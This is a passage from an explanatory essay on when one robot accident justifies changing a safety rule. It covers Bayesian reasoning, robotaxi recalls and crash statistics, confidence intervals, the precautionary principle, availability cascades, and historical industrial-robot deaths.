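Engineers can nearly always fall back on stopping an ordinary arm and cutting its power. For a normal stop, the Machinery Regulation requires cutting power to the motors once the dangerous parts have come to rest. But a humanoid that loses power while standing falls over. If it weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, some 300 times what the arm may put into a worker's chest. Only part of that energy would go into anyone underneath, but even a small part would be far too much.

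Under the Regulation, a machine may keep its power on during a pause if something monitors that it stays still. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements first. A humanoid could therefore kneel or sit down before its motors shut off, using a reserve battery if the main one has failed. However, the robot needs working balance control to kneel, and a fault in that control may be why somebody pressed the emergency stop.

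The other solution is to keep people at a distance. A robot 1.7 metres tall can land on anyone within about 1.7 metres of its feet, so keeping a circle of that radius clear, plus a margin for a stumble, would protect people from the fall. But the robot would then be too far away to hand the worker a casting.

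## The case for changing a rule after one severe failure

The engineers at the workshop estimated that their arm would trap a worker's hand once in fifty years. Suppose it crushes one in its first month. If the estimate is right, the chance of that was about one in 600, so the workshop may have been unlucky. But the engineers may also have missed something, for example that the worker straightens castings many times a day, in which case the accident is no great surprise. Acting on this one accident is justified if the second explanation has become too likely to ignore, even if it hasn't been proved.

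### An accident as evidence against the safety analysis

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined how far to trust very small probabilities, such as the risk that a particle accelerator might destroy humanity. An expert who calculates such a figure is really giving the probability of the event on the condition that the argument behind the figure is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

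P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues allow a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The second term then comes to one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the report would be a far likelier explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

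The flaw could be in the theory, in the model that applies it or in the calculation. In a robot's risk assessment, engineers might wrongly assume that two sensors never fail together, leave a hazard off the list or make a calculation error. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much one accident should count. Suppose the maker of a new household robot predicts, from its own analysis, one severe injury per 100 million hours of operation. An inspector thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the analysis is sound and a 5 percent chance that it is flawed and the true rate is one per million hours. The robots then cause one severe injury in their first million hours.

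Imagine 1,000 robot models in this position, 950 with sound analyses and 50 with flawed ones. In a million hours, a sound model has about a 1 percent chance of exactly one severe failure, so we can expect 9.4 sound models with one failure. A flawed model has a 37 percent chance of exactly one, since it may also have none or several, so we can expect 18.4 flawed models with one failure. Of the 27.8 models with one failure, 18.4 are flawed, so the inspector's belief in a flaw should rise from 5 to about 66 percent.

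A single failure is about 37 times as likely if the analysis is flawed, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a flaw by that number whatever they were before. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting belief:

| Belief in a flaw before the accident | After one severe failure in a million hours |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 1% | 27% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 20% | 90% |

An inspector who starts at 0.1 percent can reasonably call the accident bad luck, although a second one in the next million hours would raise the belief to 58 percent. One accident also shifts belief less when the two rates are closer together. In the plant with the sticking switch, the worse switch was only five times as bad as the better one. If the managers had thought there was a 5 percent chance that they had the worse switch, a death in the third year would have raised that to only about 19 percent.

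Nobody has measured how often robot safety analyses are badly wrong, so an inspector's starting estimate is partly a guess. Ord and colleagues collected some crude figures from other fields. One statistical estimate is that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of their papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that the top journals do, and serious flaws are more common than retractions. Audits of spreadsheets in real use found errors in roughly 88 percent of them. Most of those errors would not make a robot a hundred times more dangerous. Still, 0.1 percent seems too low a starting estimate, because it assumes that engineers misjudge a new machine among toddlers about as rarely as scientists have to retract a paper.

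The manufacturer will probably prefer to blame bad luck. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, the company called it an "extremely rare event" and kept its cars running, as Koopman (2024) recounts in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) consider a company that has driven many miles without a death, then has one, blames bad luck and asks to go on testing. They calculate how many more miles without a death it needs before it can make its old safety claim again. If the company had a very long clean record, this distance approaches the average distance between deaths at its target rate. For a target of a hundred times safer than human drivers, that is about 9 billion miles.

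The household robot in the example would need to run for about 3.7 million more hours without a severe failure to bring the inspector's belief back to 5 percent. The robot's maker would probably change the software long before then. Hours run on the old software would be weaker evidence about the new version, both for and against it.

### The same fault in every robot

A fleet of 100,000 household robots that each work ten hours a day accumulates a million operating hours every day. Such a fleet causes a severe injury about every hundred days if the analysis is sound, but one every day if it is flawed. In the second case, a manufacturer can expect thirty more severe injuries if it spends a month collecting data before changing the rule.

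Robots with the same software also repeat each other's mistakes in a way that people rarely do. On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, a filing with the American road safety regulator, NHTSA. The software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions. Waymo began sending a corrected version to its cars nine days after the crashes and issued a recall for up to 444 vehicles, as *Waymo issues recall after two self driving cars hit the same truck* reports.

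The second crash shouldn't count as full additional evidence in Bayes' rule, because the calculation treats failures as independent and both cars ran the same software and hit the same pickup. It did show that the first crash was repeatable, so any other car in the fleet would probably have hit the pickup too.

Companies have since recalled whole fleets at once. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software could fail to recognise construction zones on freeways, and all of them had the fault, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, recalled all its vehicles within about a month of a single event on 20 June, when one of its cars drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke, according to Barmann (2026) in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke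 and Fire Scene*.

A shared fault hurts people again only if the situation that triggers it recurs. Pickups towed backwards at an angle are uncommon, whereas road crews close freeway lanes every night. After a single failure, an investigator can therefore check how often robots meet the same situation, for example by counting roadworks, without waiting for anyone else to get hurt. Because the cars share software, one update can repair them all, but until that update exists, every car still on the road has the fault.

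### Irreversible harm and the cost of caution

The precautionary principle allows people to restrict an activity that threatens serious or irreversible harm before they have full proof of the danger. Governments adopted a version of it for the environment in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Applied to robots, the principle would let a regulator stop them after a death without having to show that they are dangerous. The manufacturer would then have to show that they are safe enough to start again. This is justified because the regulator can later lift an unnecessary restriction but cannot undo another death.

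The standard objection is that restrictions also cause deaths. In 1976, American health officials stopped a vaccination campaign against swine flu after noticing a rise in a rare nerve disorder among vaccinated people. The epidemic never came, so stopping did little damage. But Surfing Complexity's blog post *The danger of overreaction* describes a hypothetical case in which officials made the same decision, the epidemic came, and people went without the vaccine.

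Robotaxi companies can support this objection with figures. Waymo reports that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). If a ban sends Waymo's passengers back to human drivers, some of them may die in crashes that a robotaxi would have avoided. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warns that Waymo keeps changing its software, so its older miles may be a poor guide to its present cars. His warning weakens the evidence for the objection but doesn't refute it.

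A rough calculation can show when halting robotaxis would save lives. Suppose a halt moves 20 million miles of travel from robotaxis to human drivers. At the American rate for 2013 that Zhao and colleagues use, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause 0.22 deaths over that distance. Robotaxis with a tenth of the human death rate would cause 0.02, and flawed ones that kill someone every 10 million miles would cause 2. The halt therefore saves lives on average if the chance of a flaw is above about 10 percent. An official whose estimate of that chance has risen to 66 percent should stop the cars, and one whose estimate has reached only 4 percent should let them run. If they relied on the precautionary principle alone, both officials would make the same decision, because both face a possible irreversible harm.

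A halt can also lead to irreversible harm, since a passenger may die in a human-driven car while it lasts. The better argument for caution is that an investigation can clear safe robots within weeks and end an unnecessary halt, whereas officials who let dangerous robots carry on may discover their mistake only when there is another victim. This favours quick, narrow halts that last only as long as the investigation needs.

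### What one event can teach

So far, the accident has counted as one failure in so many hours. *Experiencing the Improbable*, a paper on how organisations learn, contrasts treating rare events as frequencies with studying them to work out what happened. An organisation that takes the second approach may learn a great deal from one accident.

The classic study of this kind of learning is *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (1991), in which March, Sproull and Tamuz asked what organisations do when history gives them very few cases. They described two strategies. One is to examine the event in more detail and from more points of view. The other is to simulate experience, using near misses and histories that could have happened but didn't, which is why the title includes "or fewer".

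An investigator can learn from the delivery robot that broke a visitor's hip in the hospital corridor without waiting for the further injuries that a statistical analysis would need. The investigator can compare the speed in the robot's log with the distance to the doorway and find that the robot could not have stopped in time. That explains the injury and predicts others, because the robot will hit anyone who steps out within its stopping distance and stays in its path. The investigator can then replay the log with a child in the doorway, or with the robot at its old speed of 1 metre per second. The website Clearer Thinking compares studying one case closely to taking one clock apart, which can help someone repair a different clock later.

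March and colleagues judged these methods by whether people agree on what an event means and whether they are right. The methods guarantee neither, and people can agree on an explanation that is wrong. The hospital's managers might quickly agree that the visitor should have looked before stepping out, since that conclusion would require nothing of them. Near misses are ambiguous for a similar reason. When three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone near San Francisco in November 2026, the company stressed that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, while the regulator stressed that construction workers are present in such zones. A close study is therefore most convincing when it identifies a mechanism that someone else can test, as anyone with a tape measure could test the robot's stopping distance.

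### Halting, rereading and amending

People who say that "the rules must change" after an accident may mean a temporary halt, a new interpretation or an amendment. A temporary halt stops some or all of the robots without changing the rule. A new interpretation keeps the rule's wording but changes what people take it to cover. An amendment changes the wording, usually by adding an exception or a condition, and applies until somebody changes it again.

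California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, after the three cars entered the construction zone on 5 November and another tried to get round police vehicles that were slowing traffic the next day. A spokesman called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The ban did not require a new rule against driving into a closed lane. It lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem, and the cars can still carry passengers on city streets.

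This was a response to repeated incidents, since similar ones in May had already led Waymo to pause its freeway rides. It brought them back gradually from late July, after changes that turned out not to work, which shows that a halt needs a reliable test for when to end it. Later in November the company recalled 4,488 cars over 11 entries into closed freeway lanes and still had no final fix, as Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*.

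In the hospital, a halt would mean parking the delivery robots, or holding them to 1 metre per second, while someone investigates. Suppose the hospital also has a rule that robots must slow down near people. Until the accident, the staff took "near people" to mean near people the robot could see. They could now decide that it includes anyone who might be behind a door. Like Hart's toy car in the park, this is a doubtful case, and the rule's purpose supports the wider reading. An engineer would still have to reprogram the robots to follow it. An amendment would change the wording of the rule, for example by adding that no robot may exceed 1 metre per second within three metres of any door.

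The arguments from probability, shared software and irreversible harm all support a halt, because they show that the old safety analysis has become doubtful and that waiting is dangerous. They don't show what is wrong with the rule, or whether anything is. A 66 percent belief in a flaw is enough to justify stopping the robots, but it gives staff little help in rewording the rule. Reinterpreting the existing wording also requires the close study, because staff can't sensibly extend "near people" to closed doors until they know that the doorway mattered. They can withdraw a bad interpretation fairly easily, since the rule's text hasn't changed.

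A single failure can justify amending a rule when it exposes a gap in the rule's wording. Susan Calvin found such a gap in the shortened First Law without an accident. If the hospital's rule had said "near visible people", no honest reading could have covered the visitor behind the door, and one broken hip would have been enough to show that the wording was wrong. But the accident would not show which new wording is best. A speed limit at every door would also slow deliveries to patients who need their medicine quickly, and studying one visitor's fall cannot reveal how many of those patients the limit would harm.

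## The case for waiting for accident rates

People who favour waiting argue that the hospital should judge its rule by all the harm it prevents and causes, across every robot and delivery. Everyone at the hospital knows about the visitor's broken hip, but if robots slow down at every door and a dose arrives late, a doctor may never connect the delay with the patient's slow recovery. Supporters of waiting can accept a temporary halt while somebody checks the robots, but they would leave the rule's wording alone until the robots' record is long enough to compare with the alternative, such as a porter with a trolley.

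### Estimating a rate from one accident, or none

Suppose a fleet of driverless vans has covered 5 million miles and caused one severe injury. This gives an estimate of 0.2 injuries per million miles, but very different rates could have produced the same record. Let m be the expected number of injuries over that distance. If the injuries are independent, the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare events, gives a probability of e^−m for no injury and m·e^−m for exactly one.

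A 95 percent confidence interval excludes the rates that would make the record too surprising. At its lower end, the chance of seeing even one injury is only 2.5 percent:

1 − e^−m = 0.025, so m ≈ 0.025.

At its upper end, the chance of seeing as few as one is 2.5 percent:

e^−m × (1 + m) = 0.025, so m ≈ 5.57.

Dividing by 5 gives a range from about 0.005 to 1.1 injuries per million miles, a factor of about 220. For comparison, Waymo puts the human rate of crashes with a serious injury or death at 0.21 per million miles in the cities where it operates. On this evidence, the vans could be forty times safer than human drivers or five times more dangerous. The interval narrows only as the accidents accumulate:

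| Injuries | Miles | 95% interval, injuries per million miles | Upper end divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 million | 0.005 to 1.1 | 220 |
| 10 | 50 million | 0.10 to 0.37 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 500 million | 0.16 to 0.24 | 1.5 |

The inspector who used Bayes' rule learned much more from one accident, but only because the calculation compared two rates chosen in advance. Someone with no good reason to choose those two rates can use only the interval.

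A record with no accidents has a similar limit. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of getting through n trials without one is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that 95 percent confidence allows is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n. At the plant with the sticking switch, workers open the gate 100,000 times in ten years. If the switch never sticks in that time, the managers can conclude only that it sticks less than about three times in 100,000 openings. That limit is thirty times the rate they hoped for.

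*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. At the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, p is 0.0000000109 per mile, and 3/p is 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

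Kalra and Paddock also calculated that the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate their death rate to within 20 percent, assuming they killed people at the human rate. That distance would involve about 96 deaths. To have an 80 percent chance of proving that its cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers, a company would need 11 billion miles. Unlike the 275 million figure, these longer distances rely on a bell-curve approximation, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. With one accident, the approximation even gives a lower limit below zero for the accident rate.

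### The record of driverless cars

Waymo has now nearly covered that distance, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58. The 95 percent interval for three crashes extends only to about nine, so chance cannot explain the gap.

Waymo's staff produced those figures, but outsiders have reached similar conclusions from less driving. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers 50 million Waymo miles up to 2024. Its researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Companies had to report even trivial bumps to the regulator, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only those crashes that a reasonable person would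 have reported to the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a third comparison, based on insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results.

| Who made the comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
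| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues, IIHS | 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to the police | 68% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues, IIHS | 50 million | Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer |
| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims for injury | 92% fewer |

All three comparisons concern one company because, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out, other operators do not publish their mileage. Empty cars also lower the injury figures, since nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside to get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the crashes of every American operator with those of human drivers and estimated that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that crashes in which an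 airbag inflates are also down by 82 percent, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board.

None of this shows whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers in the same places would have been in only about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would therefore have had a one in three chance of the same record. Waymo does not compare deaths separately because it considers its mileage still too small.

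### Why a vivid accident can mislead

Two crashes did far more than these tables to shape opinion about driverless cars. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged one. Teoh and colleagues note that these crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes, although the crashes may not be representative. Companies have an obvious interest in arguing that their cars should be judged by their overall record, as Cruise did. But the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents US state highway safety offices, makes the same argument. In *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often Than Human* (2026), it asks people to judge the cars by data from millions of miles and warns against overreacting to "a single viral video".

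In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people overreact when a possible outcome arouses strong emotion, because they focus on how bad it would be and give too little thought to how likely it is. They then demand regulation of dangers that will almost never occur. People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. After an earthquake, for instance, the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply, then falls steadily as the memory fades.

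Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explained how a whole society can come to overestimate a danger. For example, a video might show a delivery robot knocking over a child. Viewers who know nothing about accident rates take other people's alarm as evidence that the robots are dangerous. A councillor who doubts it keeps quiet to avoid looking callous. Each new expression of alarm makes the danger easier to recall and so more believable, until the council bans the robots. Kuran and Sunstein call this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade. They proposed guarding against it with expert review, cost-benefit analysis, and better protection for officials from sudden public demands.

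Lawyers have an older warning that hard cases make bad law. An English judge used it in 1842 in ruling against a coachman lamed by a defective mail coach. The court refused to let him sue the firm responsible for maintaining the coach, because he had no contract with it. The judge admitted that this was hard on the coachman but thought sympathy was a poor reason to bend a general rule. The case had exposed a bad rule, which courts later abandoned, so the hospital visitor can now claim from a manufacturer she has never dealt with.

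Judging risks by how vivid they are can therefore lead people to underestimate them as well as overestimate them. Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades sometimes do good by forcing attention to long-ignored problems, and Sunstein adds that people who neglect probability may treat a real risk as if it were zero. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues criticise the idea that public fear is mostly irrational, and argue that people who disagree about a danger often disagree about values. A parent may know that robotaxis are safer on average and still object that a company is testing its product on a street where children play. A lower accident rate doesn't resolve that objection, but it is still relevant to whether a particular change to the rule will protect the children.

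### Braking for every doubtful object

An amendment, like a halt, can endanger some people while protecting others. *Precautions against What* (Sunstein, 2005) argues that every precaution creates hazards of its own. Suppose a driverless car misclassifies a child at the roadside as a plastic bag and hits the child. The obvious amendment is to require cars to brake hard for any object they cannot identify with confidence. Most of these objects will be bags, and each time a car brakes for one, the driver behind will also have to brake hard and may hit the car.

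Waymo's figures give a rough idea of how many injuries are at stake. Over 271.3 million miles, its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. They also had 88 front-to-rear crashes that injured someone, compared with an expected 169. In most of those 88, another vehicle probably ran into the Waymo car, since in the IIHS sample of two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars were struck from behind 13 times and struck the car ahead only twice.

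Now suppose the amendment prevents half of the pedestrian crashes, or 3.5 over the same distance. If it raises front-to-rear crashes by just 4 percent, it causes 3.5 new ones, and the number of injury crashes stays the same. Pedestrians usually suffer worse injuries than people in cars, so someone has to decide how much more a pedestrian crash should count:

| One pedestrian crash counts as | The amendment does net harm if front-to-rear crashes rise by more than |
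|---|---|
| 1 front-to-rear crash | 4% |
| 5 front-to-rear crashes | 20% |
| 10 front-to-rear crashes | 40% |

Nobody can tell from the child's death or injury which side of these lines the amendment would fall on. Nor has anyone shown that today's cars brake too readily. Jang considered whether abrupt braking might explain why other drivers so often run into driverless cars, and found no sign of it in the data.

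The example also reveals a weakness in the case for waiting. Suppose the company adopts the amendment, drives another 271 million miles and finds that pedestrian crashes have fallen from 7 to 3. Even if the amendment had done nothing, there would be about an 8 percent chance of 3 or fewer. The company could measure the rise in front-to-rear crashes much sooner than the fall in pedestrian crashes, because front-to-rear crashes are far more common. A strict demand for statistical proof would therefore favour preventing whichever type of crash happens more often.

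### Who is behind the average

Critics also object that average safety can improve while some people become less safe. Suppose human drivers in a town injure 90 car occupants and 10 pedestrians a year, and the robotaxis that replace them injure 20 of each. Total injuries fall by 60 percent, but injuries to pedestrians double, and many of those pedestrians never ride in the robotaxis. Under Hansson's fairness condition, the town would have to show that pedestrians also gain from the change.

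The remedy is to publish separate rates for each group, but the rates for smaller groups have wider intervals. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars hit or were hit by cyclists 19 percent more often than human-driven cars. That result came from three crashes, and its interval ran from 62 percent fewer to 269 percent more. Waymo's longer record, which counts only crashes with injuries, shows 9 involving cyclists, where 65 were expected. A city that had rewritten its rules in response to the first figure would probably have been reacting to chance. Neither comparison gives separate figures for wheelchair users or small children, and it could take decades to collect enough data for them.

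An average also covers only the conditions the cars drove in. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its mileage is still limited. Its 271 million miles on ordinary streets were therefore little help in deciding whether California's freeway ban was justified.

### Software that changes along the way

A past accident rate is a guide to future accidents only if the machine stays the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the RAND calculation assumes an unchanged system driving in unchanged surroundings. Waymo pools miles from many software versions because splitting them up would leave too few crashes in each group. The company can reply that its results have held steady through many changes. In a June 2026 update, it reported that it had added airports and a new city, Atlanta, where its cars had 86 percent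 fewer crashes with injuries over 5.4 million miles.

Statisticians have also studied how far safe driving before an update can justify confidence after it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) builds on work by Strigini and others on this question. A simple version of the calculation uses the formula that Ord and colleagues applied to flawed arguments. Suppose the old software causes one death per 100 million miles, and engineers are 99 percent sure that the new version is no worse. If a bad update could make the cars at most ten times as deadly, the expected rate rises only to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If it could make them a thousand times as deadly, the expected rate rises to about 11. Before relying much on the old record, the company therefore needs tests that put an upper limit on how dangerous the update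 could be.

### Machines too new to have a record

Delay is a smaller problem for robotaxis than it was in 2016. Waymo's fleet drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that rate it covers Kalra and Paddock's 275 million in about a year and a half. The maker of a new household robot has no such fleet. By the 3/n formula, it would need 300,000 person-years without a hospital injury to show that the robot meets the sample rule's limit of one such injury per 100,000 people per year. A trial in 1,000 homes with three people each would take a hundred years. Selling 100,000 robots to households of that size would provide the person-years in one year, but if the true risk were ten times the limit, about thirty people would go to hospital that year.

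Near misses can shorten the wait because they are more common than injuries. Suppose the maker believes there is one hospital injury for every 500 near misses. The limit then corresponds to one near miss per 200 person-years, which a trial in 200 homes could test within a year. But if there is actually one injury for every 50 near misses, a robot could pass the same trial and injure people at ten times the permitted rate.

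The maker cannot safely take that ratio from human accidents, because machines fail in different ways. Jang found that the share of crashes that happened while turning across another vehicle's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes. If the mix of accidents differs this much, the number of minor incidents per death may differ too.

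Simulation can test dangerous situations without exposing anyone to them. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But people had caused these crashes, so the test could not reveal a mistake that only the software would make, such as misjudging a pickup that a tow truck is pulling backwards.

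Kalra and Paddock accepted that some uncertainty would remain even with such methods. They recommended small pilot schemes and regulations with scheduled safety reviews, so that officials can revise the requirements as evidence comes in. The household robot's maker could begin in a few hundred homes, record every near miss and agree beforehand how many would stop the trial, so that nobody has to choose that number in the week after a child is hurt.

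## The case for keeping the rule and changing how it is followed

After an accident, many investigators first ask whether anyone was following the rule. People who want to amend a rule after one accident and people who want to wait for more data both treat the accident as a test of the rule's wording instead. In most factories with fenced robots, nobody may be within a robot's reach while it can move. Before going in, a worker has to cut the machine's power and lock the switch so that nobody can turn it back on, a procedure called lockout. If a robot kills someone who went in with the power on, clearer wording would probably not have saved him, and the factory needs to find out why he went in without a lockout.

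### Forty-one deaths in 26 years

In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) counted robot-related deaths using a national census of fatal workplace injuries. The census draws on death certificates, news reports and government documents, but has no code for robots. Layne therefore searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to check that a robot was involved.

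The search found 41 deaths. Stationary robots accounted for 34 (83 percent), and in 32 cases (78 percent) a robot moving under its own power struck the victim. At least 24 people died during maintenance. Of the 17 whose type of maintenance was specified, 12 were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault.

Jobs like these interrupt production, so a worker may be tempted to do them without a lockout. Deaths are also concentrated in maintenance partly because fences work, since nobody should be within a fixed arm's reach during normal running. Layne concludes that the best way to prevent deaths from traditional industrial robots is to make sure that people follow the existing rule, which is to respect the guarded area and lock out the power for non-routine work.

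The number of deaths hardly changed over the 26 years. The last column below gives the range of yearly averages compatible with each count, calculated by the same method as for the driverless vans.

| Period | Deaths | Deaths per year | 95% interval, deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1997 | 7 | 1.2 | 0.5 to 2.4 |
| 1998–2002 | 9 | 1.8 | 0.8 to 3.4 |
| 2003–2007 | 9 | 1.8 | 0.8 to 3.4 |
| 2008–2012 | 7 | 1.4 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
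| 2013–2017 | 9 | 1.8 | 0.8 to 3.4 |

Meanwhile, the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Whether robots became safer depends on deaths per hour of exposure, and the census does not record exposure. Suppose a country has 100,000 robots, each of which needs 50 hours of work inside its fence per year, and 1.8 people die per year. Later it has 300,000 more reliable robots that need only 10 hours each, and the same number of people die. Deaths per robot have fallen by two-thirds, but the hours inside the fence have fallen from 5 million to 3 million, so deaths per hour have risen by 67 percent. Layne's figures cannot show whether something like this happened in the United States.

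The intervals are also so wide that the true average could have doubled between two periods without a detectable change in the counts. Layne believes the search missed some deaths, and it probably missed more in the early years, when the descriptions were shorter.

Studies of injuries have the same limitation, but they add detail about the injuries themselves. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that American employers sent to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, mainly resulting in finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mainly resulting in fractures to the legs and feet. The study recommends guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or foot, so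 it relies more on changing the equipment than on changing how workers behave.

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims, most of them for minor injuries. Claims per year fell by 51 percent over the period, and claims for injuries that kept someone off work for at least eight days fell by 61 percent. Safer robots could explain the drop, but so could a decline in factory jobs.

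### Three men within a robot's reach

Robert Williams, aged 25, worked at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, where one-ton automated carts made by Litton carried parts to and from tall storage racks. In January 1979 the system was malfunctioning, and Williams climbed to the third level. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), he was investigating the malfunction, while Posch writes that he had been asked to fetch parts by hand. A cart struck him from behind and crushed him. The machine kept running, and nobody found him for half an hour.

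According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, Williams's family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury awarded the family $10 million. Litton settled for less without admitting negligence, then tried to recover the money from Ford. Litton said Ford had promised to train its employees and to let nobody into the storage area unless the lockout was on. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), because the family had sued over Litton's own fault and Ford had never expressly agreed to cover such damages. The court therefore did not need to decide whether Ford had broken its promise. If Litton and the family were both right, there was a sound rule that Ford did not enforce, and Williams had no other protection.

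Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died in July 1981 at a Kawasaki factory in Akashi, Japan, while trying to repair a robot. Unhooking the safety fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada jumped over the fence and apparently switched the robot on by accident. It pinned him against another machine, and his colleagues did not know how to stop it. Repairers sometimes have reason to leave the power on, because a fault may not show when the machine is off, but nobody knows whether Urada left it on for that reason. After his death, the factory removed the robot and put fences as tall as a man around its other two.

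The third case is the best documented. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes a Michigan company that had bought a used robot to automate a die-casting machine. About once a minute, the robot took a casting from the machine, dipped it in a cooling tank and put it into a press. A safety rail had a gate wired to the robot, but there were gaps at both ends of the rail, one of them 32 inches wide, about the width of a door.

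The operator was 34 and had fifteen years' experience in die casting. Three weeks before the accident, he had finished a week-long course in which the manufacturer warned him not to enter the robot's area while it was running. Colleagues had seen him in there before and warned him too. On 21 July 1984 he went in again, probably to blow scrap metal off the floor with an air hose. The back of the robot swung round and pinned him against a steel pole meant to stop the arm if it moved erratically. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest.

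A worker at the next machine heard the air hose hiss for ten to fifteen minutes and then went to check. Colleagues tried and failed to move the robot with its hand-held controller. The director of manufacturing freed the operator using a controller from another robot, but the operator died five days later.

NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* concluded that the major factor "may have been the behavior of the victim", but its first two recommendations concern the equipment. It advised companies to use fences instead of rails and warned that free-standing poles can trap people. The company closed the gaps with a chain-link fence but did not change the rule against entering while the robot was running.

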